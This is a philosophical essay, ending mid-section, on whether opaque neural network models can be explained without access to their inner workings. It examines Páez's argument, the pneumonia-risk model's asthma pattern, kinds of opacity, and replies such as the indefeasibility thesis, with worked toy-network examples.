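# Can an Opaque Model Be Explained Without Access to Its Inner Workings?

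## What an opaque model is and what it would take to explain one

An opaque model is a computer model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even if every number in it is on record. Most opaque models today are neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. In medicine, researchers have built them to read scans, predict acute illness and plan treatment. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to explain why such models give the outputs they do. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), it became an organised field with a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2016. Some philosophers doubt that a model can be explained from the outside. Andrés Páez argued in 2019 that nobody can reach a true explanation of a thing without access either to its inner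 workings or to the complete causal or probabilistic context that determines its properties. Judging that claim requires a clear account of what opacity is and what an explanation has to deliver. A medical model from the 1990s is a good place to start on both.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a large project across several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models the project could train. Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who lived, so guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset neural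 networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77. On a second dataset the gap was only about 0.02.

The project also tested a system that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but anyone could read its rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but the pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent home the patients whom intensive care had been saving.

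The team never saw the asthma rule inside the neural network, but inferred that it was there because the network was more accurate than the readable model and had been trained on the same data. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients. But they worried that the network had also learned other such patterns, which no readable model had exposed. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same wrong lesson about asthma but let them correct it by changing one number.

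Later work gave the worry some support. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that a newer, readable model trained on the old data also assigned lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes the 1990s network had learned these patterns too, though this is again an inference from a different model.

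In *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, the medical ethicist Jonathan Adams (2023) asks the reader to imagine being a hospital doctor who has to decide which pneumonia patients to admit, and to whom a colleague offers the model. The model and the asthma pattern come from the real project. The doctor, the colleague's offer and the use on the ward are hypothetical, as Adams makes clear, and the project never used the network on patients. In Adams's version, the model definitely contains the asthma flaw, whereas the original team had to guess whether theirs did. Like the team, Adams sees the main problem as the unknown number of other flaws hidden in the model.

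### How a neural network computes

The dataset that Caruana and colleagues reused in 2015 describes each of 14,199 patients by 46 features, among them age, heart rate, blood tests and findings from a chest X-ray. A neural network takes a list of numbers like this and passes it through layers of simple units called neurons. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function σ, which works roughly like a threshold:

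output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the prediction, here a probability of death. An algorithm, not an engineer, sets each weight during training. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the network's predictions with what happened to the patients, and changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error.

The asthma problem was easy to fix in the logistic regression, where asthma has one weight. Changing that weight from negative to positive makes asthma raise the predicted risk. The problem was hard to fix in the neural network because asthma has no single weight there. Suppose the network had one layer of 20 neurons between the 46 features and the output, and so 46 × 20 + 20 = 940 weights. Asthma would enter through 20 of them, and because of σ the effect of each would depend on the patient's other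 45 values.

### Kinds of opacity

People call models opaque for different reasons. One is secrecy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. According to the paper, the program's owner keeps it private, though its documentation suggests that it is not too complicated to follow. Another reason is lack of expertise. A doctor who never learned statistics cannot read a logistic regression, but a colleague who did can. The philosophical dispute is about the opacity that remains after disclosure has removed the secrecy and teaching has supplied the expertise.

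In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature they are. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that both kinds of opacity are relative to a person and come in degrees, but that ordinary opacity can shrink to nothing as the person learns, while no amount of study can reduce essential opacity below a certain level. According to Beisbart and Räz (2022) in *Philosophy of science at sea*, deep neural networks, those with many layers, are essentially opaque because no human can follow in reasonable time either the computations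 of training or those that lead from one input to one output. This is hard to dispute for networks with billions of parameters.

Size is not the only source of opacity. With a calculator and an afternoon, a person could work through one prediction using the toy network's 940 weights, check every step, and still have no idea what the seventh neuron stands for. Humphreys later called this representational opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) explains it by contrast with ordinary scientific models, where a variable usually stands for something scientists can name, such as a temperature or a dose. In a deep network, many neurons together represent one feature, each neuron helps represent many features, and some of what they represent may match no human concept. Whether a small network is *essentially* opaque then depends on whether the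 meanings of its neurons count among the relevant elements. Humphreys left that open, saying only that what is relevant varies with the kind of process.

Finally, learning opacity concerns how a network came by its weights. Even designers who have the training data, the code and a log of every update face it. Stein and Raidl trace it to the dynamics of training, in which small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones. Two hospitals could train the same design on the same records and end up with different networks, and nobody could tell why a given weight took the value it did. They argue that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing the sensitivity would change how networks learn. Learning opacity matters less than it may seem for explaining a single output. A doctor can explain a fracture by a fall without knowing how the bone grew. Similarly, someone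 might explain what a finished network does with a patient's record without knowing how training produced the network.

### What counts as an explanation

Explanations answer why-questions. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) uses the traditional names for the two parts of an explanation. The *explanandum* is what is to be explained, for example that a woman's ankles are swollen. The *explanans* is what explains it, in this case that her heart pumps too weakly, so blood backs up in her veins and the pressure drives fluid into the tissue.

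*Factivity* is the condition that an account explains something only if it is true. The asthma story shows how strict this condition is. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues stated the intensive-care account as fact. Two years later, Caruana said that the doctors had considered the odd rule at a project meeting and offered the account as what had *probably* happened, adding that people with asthma may notice trouble with their breathing sooner and come in earlier. The intensive-care account is very plausible. But if the asthma patients in the records survived only because they were younger, then intensive care does not explain their survival, even if many people found the account convincing.

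*Explanatory knowledge* is knowledge of a true answer to a why-question. A nurse can know from a thermometer that a patient has a fever without knowing why, which the doctor learns by tracing the fever to an infected catheter. Prediction doesn't require such knowledge. Ratti notes that models in cancer genomics sort tumours into useful molecular classes, although biologists cannot turn the models' contents into an account of how the cancer works. Understanding is less closely tied to explanation, since some of the philosophers whom Beisbart and Räz review think it takes abilities beyond knowing an explanation, while others allow that a person can understand a subject without having an explanation.

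### Two things to explain

Suppose the neural network gives a woman with asthma and pneumonia a low probability of death. A doctor who asks why could be asking why the model produced this number for this record, or why the woman is ill and why her risk is what it is. An answer to the first question might be that her record lists asthma and that asthma went with survival in the training data. That could be true of the model, but it would be a false explanation of the patient's risk, because asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. Relying on that explanation could kill her.

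A person can understand why a model gave a particular output without understanding the condition it detects, or the reverse. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee on models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. This discovery helps explain why a model classified an X-ray as positive, but not why the patient is infected. A lung specialist looking at the same X-ray may be able to explain the infection but not the model's classification.

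The two questions are easy to confuse, partly because "explanation" is used for both. Most XAI methods aim to show how a model works, as Schuster and Boge say, and Afroogh and colleagues put "explanation" in quotation marks for much the same reason when they define it as the field uses it. Users often want to understand what the model was trained on instead. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, observe that scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics apply these methods in the hope of gaining that insight. The desire is even stronger in medicine, because clinicians want explanations they can use to decide what to do. Even the question about the patient has more than one good answer, depending on who asks. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, contrast emergency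 doctors, who look for an immediate cause they can act on, with specialists in preventive medicine, who look further back to habits and inherited risk.

Schuster and Boge also allow that the thing to be explained may be the structure in the data that a model has picked up. In the pneumonia case, that means asking why the asthma patients in the records died less often, which is a question about patients and hospitals even though the model prompted it. Treatment in intensive care is not among the 46 features in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues describe, so even a complete inspection of a network trained on those features would not have revealed its role. The answer came from doctors who knew how hospitals treat people with asthma.

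How much the difference matters depends on how the prediction is used. Caruana points out that an insurer could use the low figure for asthma patients as it stands, because the insurer wants to know how many patients will die under their usual care, which includes intensive care. An admitting doctor has to decide whether the woman gets that care, and so needs to know what would happen to her at home. The doctor cannot learn this from a correct explanation of why the network predicted a low risk.

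## The argument that explanation needs access

Páez made the argument in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a paper that urges researchers to aim for understanding of opaque models and to stop looking for explanations of them. The argument takes up about a page, and Páez does not number its steps. Put in order, they are roughly these:

1. An account explains something only if it is true.
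2. To reach true explanatory information about a thing, people need epistemic access either to its inner workings or to the complete causal or probabilistic context that determines its properties.
3. With an opaque model, people have neither kind of access.
4. So nobody can explain a specific output of an opaque model, in the sense of "explain" that is traditional in the philosophy of science.

Having epistemic access to something means, loosely, being in a position to know about it. Páez uses the phrase without defining it, and this causes much of the trouble with the argument.

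He defends premise 1 by arguing that without it, discarded theories would still count as explanations. Ptolemy's astronomy, which had the sun circling the earth, would explain the motions of the planets. He bases premise 2 on theories of explanation. Depending on the theory, an explanation must give a thing's causal structure, the laws that determine it, or the factors that make it more or less probable. Someone who couldn't find out any of these would have nothing true to put in the explanans.

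Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, summarise Páez without mentioning access. On their reading, the conclusion follows from premise 1 because the simple models that XAI researchers build to imitate opaque ones are coarse approximations, and so false. Páez does think these models are false, but that would only show that these particular explanations fail. Somebody might still find a true one another way, and he needs the claim about access to rule that out.

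### Why the "or" matters

Write E for having a true explanation of an output, W for access to the model's inner workings and C for access to the complete context. The argument then has this form:

E requires (W or C); not W and not C; therefore not E.

If a model lacked only W, it would not follow that the model can't be explained, because people often explain things without knowing their inner workings. For decades before anyone knew how aspirin works, doctors explained that a headache had eased because the patient took aspirin.

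Yet nearly all of Páez's support for premise 3 concerns inner workings. He says that general knowledge of a deep network's structure is not enough to explain a decision, and that examining all its weights and biases (the constants that the neurons add) would not help either. He adds that nobody can trace the network's successes and failures to particular paths through its hidden layers, the ones between input and output.

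He says much less about context. He includes the training set among the things it would not help to examine, and later says that people who change a model's inputs and watch its outputs get generalisations with "a very weak inductive base". That is a reason to be careful with such experiments, but it doesn't show that it's impossible to find out which factors make a difference to an output. A network is in one respect unusually easy to experiment on. Anyone who can run the pneumonia network can change the asthma entry in a record, leave the other 45 values alone, and see what happens to the predicted risk, which no doctor can do with a patient.

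### What the argument leaves alone

Páez attributes premise 2 to "objectivist" theories of explanation. In these theories, whether one thing explains another depends on the facts, regardless of who is asking. In a footnote, he sets aside the pragmatic theories of Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein because he thinks they lack any objectivity.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that the question's context determines which alternatives the questioner has in mind and what kind of information is relevant. Suppose a doctor asks why the network gave one patient a low risk and another a high one. If their records differ only in whether they list asthma, pointing to that difference may be all the doctor wanted, although it leaves out almost everything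 about the network. Someone with van Fraassen's view could therefore reject premise 2. They could still accept premise 1, because van Fraassen's rules require the answer to be true.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a serious objection to theories of this kind. They complained that van Fraassen puts no limits on what can count as relevant, so the position of the planets could "explain" when a person died, for anyone who takes astral influence to be relevant. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules astral influence out, but then current science, more than his theory, separates explanations from non-explanations. Páez is entitled to leave such theories aside, but his argument then gives people who accept one no reason to accept his conclusion.

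He also grants that people can truthfully explain a black box's general design and purpose, but he denies that this explains any specific decision. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, makes a similar point about European data protection law. Taylor says that citing the opaque system that made a decision is an answer of a sort to why it was made, but a clearly inadequate one for most purposes. In the pneumonia case, "Because engineers trained the network to estimate the risk of death" is equally true of every patient's score, so it doesn't explain why one score is low and another high.

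### Having the numbers and following them

Access to a network's inner workings can mean having its weights on file, or being able to follow how those weights turn a record into a prediction. Many people have the first kind of access. Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers typically have the values of a model's parameters, yet are often the first to ask for further explanations. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) describes the inner logic of such models as "formally accessible" but opaque even to expert users. It gives the example of a model that helps radiologists find abnormalities in chest X-rays but that its own developers cannot interpret.

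If access means having the weights, premise 3 is false for any hospital that trained its own network. If it means being able to follow them, the half of premise 3 about inner workings is true almost by definition, since a model is opaque when people can't follow how it works. But premise 2 then becomes hard to defend, because it implies that nobody can explain an output from a model's inner workings without being able to follow the computation. Factivity doesn't support that claim. Carl Hempel, whom Páez cites for the factivity condition, required the sentences in the explanans to be true, to include a law of nature, and to entail what they explain, but he did not require that anyone find them easy to follow.

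The argument is most persuasive to a reader who switches between the two meanings of access, because no single meaning makes both premise 2 and premise 3 obvious. Premise 2 sounds obvious if access means having information, since nobody can truthfully describe a mechanism they have no information about, while premise 3 sounds obvious if access means following.

In 2019 Páez was mostly concerned with whether people can follow a model's workings, since he imagined them examining all the weights and still failing to understand. In *Axe the X in XAI*, a chapter from 2024, he goes further and says that people have no direct access to a network's hidden layers and cannot verify its weights. He bases this on the identifiability problem, which is that many different weight settings can fit the same training data equally well. For example, swapping two neurons in the pneumonia network's single hidden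 layer, along with all their weights, would leave every prediction unchanged. Páez infers that nobody can tell which of the equivalent models produced a given output. He grants that a true description of the model exists, but places it in what the philosopher Karl Popper called World 3, "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

This confuses being unable to follow the network with having no access to it. Identifiability is a problem for someone trying to work out the weights from the patients' records. The hospital that runs the network doesn't need to do that, because its computer has to read the weights from a file to make any prediction, and an engineer can read the same file. Páez would be right about a doctor who can reach a company's model only over the internet, but that doctor lacks access because the company keeps the weights secret, and it could release them.

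### Part or all, now or ever

The word "complete" makes premise 2 very demanding. Páez takes it from one of Salmon's rules for statistical explanations, and not every objectivist theory has a similar requirement. On Salmon's later theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an explanation traces the causal processes that led to an event, "or at least some portion of these". In an example from Michael Scriven, a man explains why an inkwell tipped over by saying that he hit the desk with his knee, though he may know little physics and nothing about what else affected the inkwell. Hempel answered that the man tacitly claims that some law connects knocks with spills, but even on Hempel's view the man doesn't have to state the law.

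If explanation always required complete access, doctors could explain very little, since nobody knows every factor behind a case of pneumonia. It is much more plausible that people need access to at least some part of the workings or the context that makes a difference to the output. But then premise 3 would have to be that people lack even partial access, and the fact that nobody can take in a whole network is not enough to show that.

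Zednik thinks that for explaining what a deep network does, knowing the high-level features it has learned arguably matters more than knowing its weights. Which elements matter also depends on who needs the explanation. In a system that assesses loan applicants, a bank teller has to know what the variables for income and address are, while the engineer who maintains the system has to find and change the variables between input and output.

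Páez is also inconsistent about whether access is missing or impossible. Early in the 2019 paper he writes that explanation is impossible "in most cases", and limits a related claim to "the present stage of AI". Near the end he says that machine learning makes it impossible in principle to meet the factivity condition for understanding why a model decided as it did. His reason is that the functions involved may be extremely complex, with millions of interdependent values. That complexity makes the task difficult, but it could become easier. Zednik treats even what Humphreys called essential opacity as a practical limit that depends on a person's time, money and computing power, so better techniques can reduce it.

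Writers still disagree about whether neural networks are opaque in principle. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls any system based on them opaque both in practice and in principle. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) is more cautious about large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots. It argues that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and that it is "by no means obvious" that they could always do so afterwards. If explanation needs access, a doctor who has to decide tonight will have no explanation if nobody has access tonight. But to show that nobody *can* explain an output, the argument must show that nobody could get access, and Páez's evidence is mostly about what people were unable to follow in 2019.

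### The appeal to randomness

Páez also supports premise 3 with a reason he credits to an anonymous reviewer. Many black boxes, including deep neural networks, are stochastic because developers introduce randomness when they select data, train the model and evaluate it.

All of these are stages in making or testing a model. Developers may draw the starting weights at random, but the weights don't change after training, so the pneumonia network assigns the same risk to a given record every time. Randomness in training therefore adds to learning opacity but doesn't make it harder to explain what the finished network does.

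Páez says as much in the 2024 chapter. He argues that one could not explain an output statistically, by showing that the network's parameters made it highly probable, because "the trained model does not behave stochastically". This is not entirely consistent with his statement a few pages earlier that repeating the sampling might produce a different decision. But the two works he cites there are about methods for interpreting models. Some of those methods, such as LIME, test many altered versions of an input and can give a different explanation on each run, even though the network's output for the original input stays the same.

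Chatbots often answer the same question differently, so they seem to be a counterexample. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why their answers vary. The network computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a separate step then picks one at random. Developers can make the chatbot always take the most probable piece instead, but answers may still vary, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can therefore affect the result. If a computer adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The number of requests that a server handles at once can change the order of addition, and so change the result slightly. Given exactly the same set of requests, the network's computation gives the same result every time, and the company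 also describes how to remove the dependence on the server's load. An engineer who had recorded the random choices and the load could in principle reproduce an answer exactly on the same equipment.

Some objectivist theories allow explanation even when an outcome is truly random. Páez borrows the word "complete" from one of them, which Salmon designed to cover chance outcomes. Suppose only 20 per cent of patients with a treatable throat infection recover quickly on penicillin. On Salmon's theory, the drug and the type of infection can still help explain why a particular patient recovered quickly. Salmon accepted the odd consequence that the same facts would also explain why another patient in the same position did not.

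Without randomness, the argument loses more than one piece of evidence. If a network's weights and a patient's record together determine the output, then a true derivation of the output from them exists, by arithmetic. Páez needs another reason why that derivation does not explain the output. He can still say that it is too long and tangled for anyone to follow. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) attributes a similar dilemma to Beisbart and Räz: explanations have to be true, but modern networks are so complex that people can comprehend them only through simplifications. This is a real problem about what people can comprehend, but it would be just as serious if they had every number in the network.

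### Taking an expert's word

Premise 2 allows people to know an explanation that someone else found. Páez himself holds that people can get explanatory knowledge from someone else's word, though understanding takes more. In his example, a man has often heard from serious news outlets that greenhouse gases are warming the earth, but has never thought about how. Páez says that the man *knows* why the earth is warming but does not *understand* why, since he could not say, for instance, what a huge volcanic eruption would do to global temperatures.

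A doctor might learn in the same way why a model gave an output. Suppose an engineer establishes by experiment that a model classified an X-ray as showing Covid-19 because of the position of the patient's shoulders, and tells the doctor. The doctor now knows why the model gave that result without having examined its inner workings, though she may have no idea what it would do with the next X-ray. This fits Páez's view that nobody should expect doctors to become computer scientists.

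This only works if the engineer found out why the model gave its output. If the engineer was guessing, the doctor has only a guess, even if it is right. And if premise 3 is true of everybody, there is no expert to ask. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, reports a related argument by the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen that scientists have to be able to trust one another, and that nobody can take proper responsibility for the workings of an opaque AI application. Peters disagrees that trust in AI-based science needs full transparency. But trusting a result is different from knowing why a model produced it. An engineer who assures a doctor that a model is right 95 per cent of the time may give her a good reason to believe its output without telling her why the model gave it.

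Asking a language model how it works is no substitute for asking an expert because, as Crooked Timber observes, the model has no insight into its inner workings.

### The claim in the hospital

Adams applies Páez's claim to the imagined doctor who uses the pneumonia model to decide on admissions, as part of a case for making "explicability" a principle of medical ethics. Adams quotes premise 2 almost in full but introduces it as true "at least on one understanding of explanation", and draws a milder conclusion than Páez does: a doctor who knows in general what the model is for may still find it *difficult*, "in at least some cases", to say why the hospital took in one patient and sent another home. This claim is easier to defend. People can explain a low score that comes from the asthma pattern, because Adams tells the reader where the pattern came from, but the worry is about the other patterns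 that nobody has found.

Páez and Adams also want different things explained. Páez asks why a model gave an output, whereas Adams asks why a hospital admitted one patient and not another. The doctor can truthfully answer part of Adams's question without access to the network, by saying that the model gave the second patient a low risk and that the hospital treats low-risk patients at home. But the doctor may be unable to explain why the model gave that patient a low risk.

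Later in the paper Adams relies on the other alternative in Páez's "or", which is context. Critics had objected that doctors are black boxes too, since people are often wrong about their own reasons. Adams replies that even when a doctor cannot state those reasons, others can find them in the doctor's social environment, in the norms that doctors absorb as they train. This explains a decision from its context, without access to the inner workings of the doctor's brain. But nobody has access to the *complete* context of a doctor's decision. If part of the context is enough to explain what a doctor does, it isn't clear why part of it could never be enough for a model. Adams's answer is that a model's outputs, unlike a doctor's decisions, have no reliable link to such norms. That may be so, but social norms are only one kind of context. The asthma pattern came from the way hospitals treated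 their patients, and doctors worked that out without looking inside the network.

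## Whether a full list of a network's weights already explains its output

The most direct reply to Páez comes from *What is Interpretability?* (2020), in which Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that deriving an output from a patient's record and the network's weights already explains the output, however long the derivation is. They were also responding to a common belief that more accurate medical AI networks are harder to explain. In their view, complex networks are just as explainable as simple ones, but people lose the ability to understand the explanations as networks grow.

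### The indefeasibility thesis

The central claim of Erasmus and colleagues, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. They go through established theories of explanation and argue that none of them limits how complex an explanation can be.

The oldest of these is the deductive-nomological account, which Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. On this account, an explanation deduces the fact to be explained from true premises, at least one of which is a law that the deduction needs. Suppose a steel ball starts to move across a flat table. The premises are the law that magnets attract steel and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close. A physicist could replace the simple law with several detailed ones that together imply it, and add facts about friction and the distance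 to the magnet. The argument would be harder to follow, but it would still be a valid deduction from true premises.

Salmon's 1984 causal-mechanical account requires an explanation to show how an event fits into the causal structure of the world by citing some of the processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process, such as a sound wave, carries its own structure, or a mark made on it, continuously through space and time. An interaction happens when processes meet and change one another. Two sound waves that are mirror images cancel out when they meet, which is how noise cancellation works.

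The new mechanists are philosophers who mostly write about biology. They explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that regularly produce it and what those parts do, from a starting condition to a final one, without gaps. For example, a cell begins to make a protein when a strand of messenger RNA binds to a ribosome, and finishes when the ribosome releases the protein. Discovering more parts and steps in between makes the description more complicated, but it still describes a mechanism.

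Erasmus and colleagues argue in the same way about explanations from statistical laws. The thesis is easy to accept, since none of these theories limits the number of premises or parts. But it implies only that a long explanation is still an explanation, not that every phenomenon has an explanation somebody can state, so they still have to show that a network's output has one.

### The breast-density classifier

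Their example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to judge the density of breast tissue from a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer. The first 17 of the network's 18 layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small grids of weights across the image. The last layer turns the result into a probability for each of four categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. The standard version of this design, ResNet-18, has around 11 million weights.

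According to Erasmus and colleagues, the developers used 58,894 mammograms taken from 39,272 women between January 2009 and May 2011. They trained the network on 41,479 of these and tested it on 8,977. It chose the same density category as expert radiologists in 77 per cent of cases, and agreed with them on the simpler question of whether the tissue was dense in 87 per cent. When the hospital tried the network in its clinic, agreement was 90 per cent on the category and 94 per cent on the simpler question. These results, published in 2019, measure agreement with radiologists, not whether any of the women developed cancer.

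Erasmus and colleagues would give a deductive-nomological explanation of why the network put an image in a certain class by listing every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction. For a causal-mechanical explanation, they treat the image's passage through the layers as the causal processes and the signals between neurons as the interactions. In the new-mechanist version, neurons and layers are the parts, and signalling is what they do. The image and the network's configuration are the starting condition, and the classification is the final one. They could also describe the computer's circuits, but they stop at neurons because explanations in any field usually stop at whatever that field treats as basic.

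They call these explanation-sketches, and the causal and mechanist ones contain very little detail. Every mammogram the network has classified passed through 18 layers of neurons that signal to one another, so that fact can't explain why the network called one woman's tissue dense and another's fatty. Explaining the difference would require adding the weights and the pixels, and all three explanations would then consist largely of the same list of numbers. The reply to Páez therefore depends on whether that list explains anything.

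### A network small enough to work through

Imagine a tiny network that sorts pneumonia patients by risk, using only two facts about them. Let x₁ be 1 if the patient is breathing fast and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if the record lists asthma and 0 if not. The network has two hidden neurons, and for σ it uses a common function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

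h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5

If the score is above 0, the program prints "high risk", and otherwise "low risk".

A woman with asthma arrives, breathing fast, so both inputs are 1. Then h₁ = max(0, 2 − 1) = 1, h₂ = max(0, −1 + 1) = 0, and the score is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The program prints "high risk". Only four kinds of patient are possible, and the same arithmetic covers all of them:

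| Breathing fast (x₁) | Asthma (x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | low risk |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | high risk |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | low risk |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | high risk |

The derivation seems to explain why the program printed "high risk" for the woman, since every premise is true, the conclusion follows from them, and no step is hidden.

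But the derivation also contains a good deal that had nothing to do with the output. The table shows that the program prints "high risk" exactly when the patient is breathing fast. Asthma lowers the score, but never enough to change the label. Deleting h₂ would leave the label unchanged for all four kinds of patient. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) separates the open question of why a person got a certain prediction from the narrower question of why they got that prediction and not another. The full derivation may answer the open question. The answer to the narrower one is that the patient was breathing fast, which a reader of the derivation has to work out by comparing her with other patients.

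The deductive-nomological account lets in irrelevant premises. In a well-known example, someone casts a spell on some salt and then dissolves it in water. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so the deduction is valid, though the spell did nothing. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a premise about the spell makes the explanation markedly worse, but say it is still an explanation. They also say that the complexity of highly accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. The neuron h₂ is a reason to doubt that second claim, because the network computes with it every time but it never changes a label.

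The deductive-nomological account also lets derivations run backwards. From the weights, the woman's asthma and her score of 0.5, anyone can deduce that she is breathing fast, since otherwise the score would be −2.5. But her pneumonia, not the score, explains why she is breathing fast. Räz notes that the account soon turned out to be inadequate, and Páez says that philosophers now regard it as a museum piece. So Erasmus and colleagues need to show both that a network's outputs meet Hempel's conditions and that the derivation identifies what the output depended on.

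### Are the weights laws?

Páez first replies, in the 2024 chapter *Axe the X in XAI*, that the claim that opaque models are explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, since every output then has one. It is false if it means that somebody can always state the explanation truthfully. Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading, because people who call for explainable AI want explanations that someone can give them. The remaining question is whether anyone can truthfully state one.

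Páez argues that a description of a network contains no laws. Hempel held that a law must have a general form and that a finite list of particular facts cannot be one. The sentence "the weight from x₁ to h₁ is 2" states a fact about a single network, and Páez says a description of the whole network is just a "conjunction of singular sentences" like this one.

He is right about the list, but the derivation also uses the rule that each neuron multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds a constant, and applies σ. This rule is general, since it holds for any inputs and weights. Hempel's schema separates laws from particular facts, and the weights can go with the facts, next to the patient's record. Erasmus and colleagues invited the objection by putting the weights among the law-like premises, but their argument doesn't need them there.

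The rule can help explain the output even if it is not a law of nature. Engineers chose it, and it holds only while the computer works properly. But doctors explain a great deal with the generalisation that hearts pump blood, which also holds only while hearts work properly.

It is unclear whether Páez thinks trained models are general. He writes that there is "nothing general in a trained ML model", but a few pages earlier, while arguing that theories designed to explain single events cannot explain a whole model, he says that such models accept infinitely many inputs and that "their abstract nature makes them akin to a law of nature". The earlier remark is closer to the truth, because the tiny network's formula implies both the woman's score and what it would have been if she had been breathing normally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*,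 Hempel agreed that supporting claims about what would have happened distinguishes laws from accidental generalisations, but he thought such claims too puzzling to help define what a law is.

He also objects that in a network the effect of one input depends on all the others, so nobody can make sense of how inputs relate to outputs. Inputs interact in the tiny network too. Asthma lowers the score by 1 in a patient who is breathing fast and by 2 in a patient who isn't, but both effects are easy to state. With thousands of inputs, nobody could take in all the combinations. Erasmus and colleagues would agree, since that is what they mean by losing understanding.

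### Numbers and physical causes

Páez argues against the causal-mechanical and new-mechanist accounts on the grounds that nothing in a network is a cause. Each neuron passes a number to the next, not a physical quantity. Calling that number a signal is an analogy with the brain, and an analogy fails the factivity condition because it is not a true description. The computer that runs the network does contain physical causes, but Páez sees no way to match them with the operations in the hidden layers. He also cites the philosopher Juan Durán's point that each run of a program involves different physical elements.

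Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, partly agrees. On this view a network, like other software, is an abstract object that can run on many different machines. Strictly speaking, nothing inside it causes anything, so Salmon's account doesn't apply to it directly. But Buijsman thinks people can still explain a network's outputs, because they depend on the inputs and the weights and could have been different if those had been different. The easiest way to find out how the output would change is to run the program with those differences. If the code has no bugs and the machine has no faults, the results also hold for the abstract network.

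Buijsman concedes more than necessary in his reply. A doctor who asks why the screen shows "high risk" is asking about a physical event. The computer stores the value of h₁ as a pattern of electrical charge. If an engineer overwrites the 1 with a 3 while the computer is halfway through calculating the woman's score, the score becomes 2.5, which is close to what Salmon meant by a process carrying a mark. Engineers can match charges with operations because they designed the chips and software so that the two correspond. A computation can still be a mechanism even though each run uses different physical elements. Cells also use different ribosomes each time they make a protein, and protein synthesis is a standard example of a mechanism.

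Other philosophers have continued to apply mechanistic explanation to AI. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) defends this approach partly because it can uncover elements that traditional methods may overlook.

### Many settings of the weights, one behaviour

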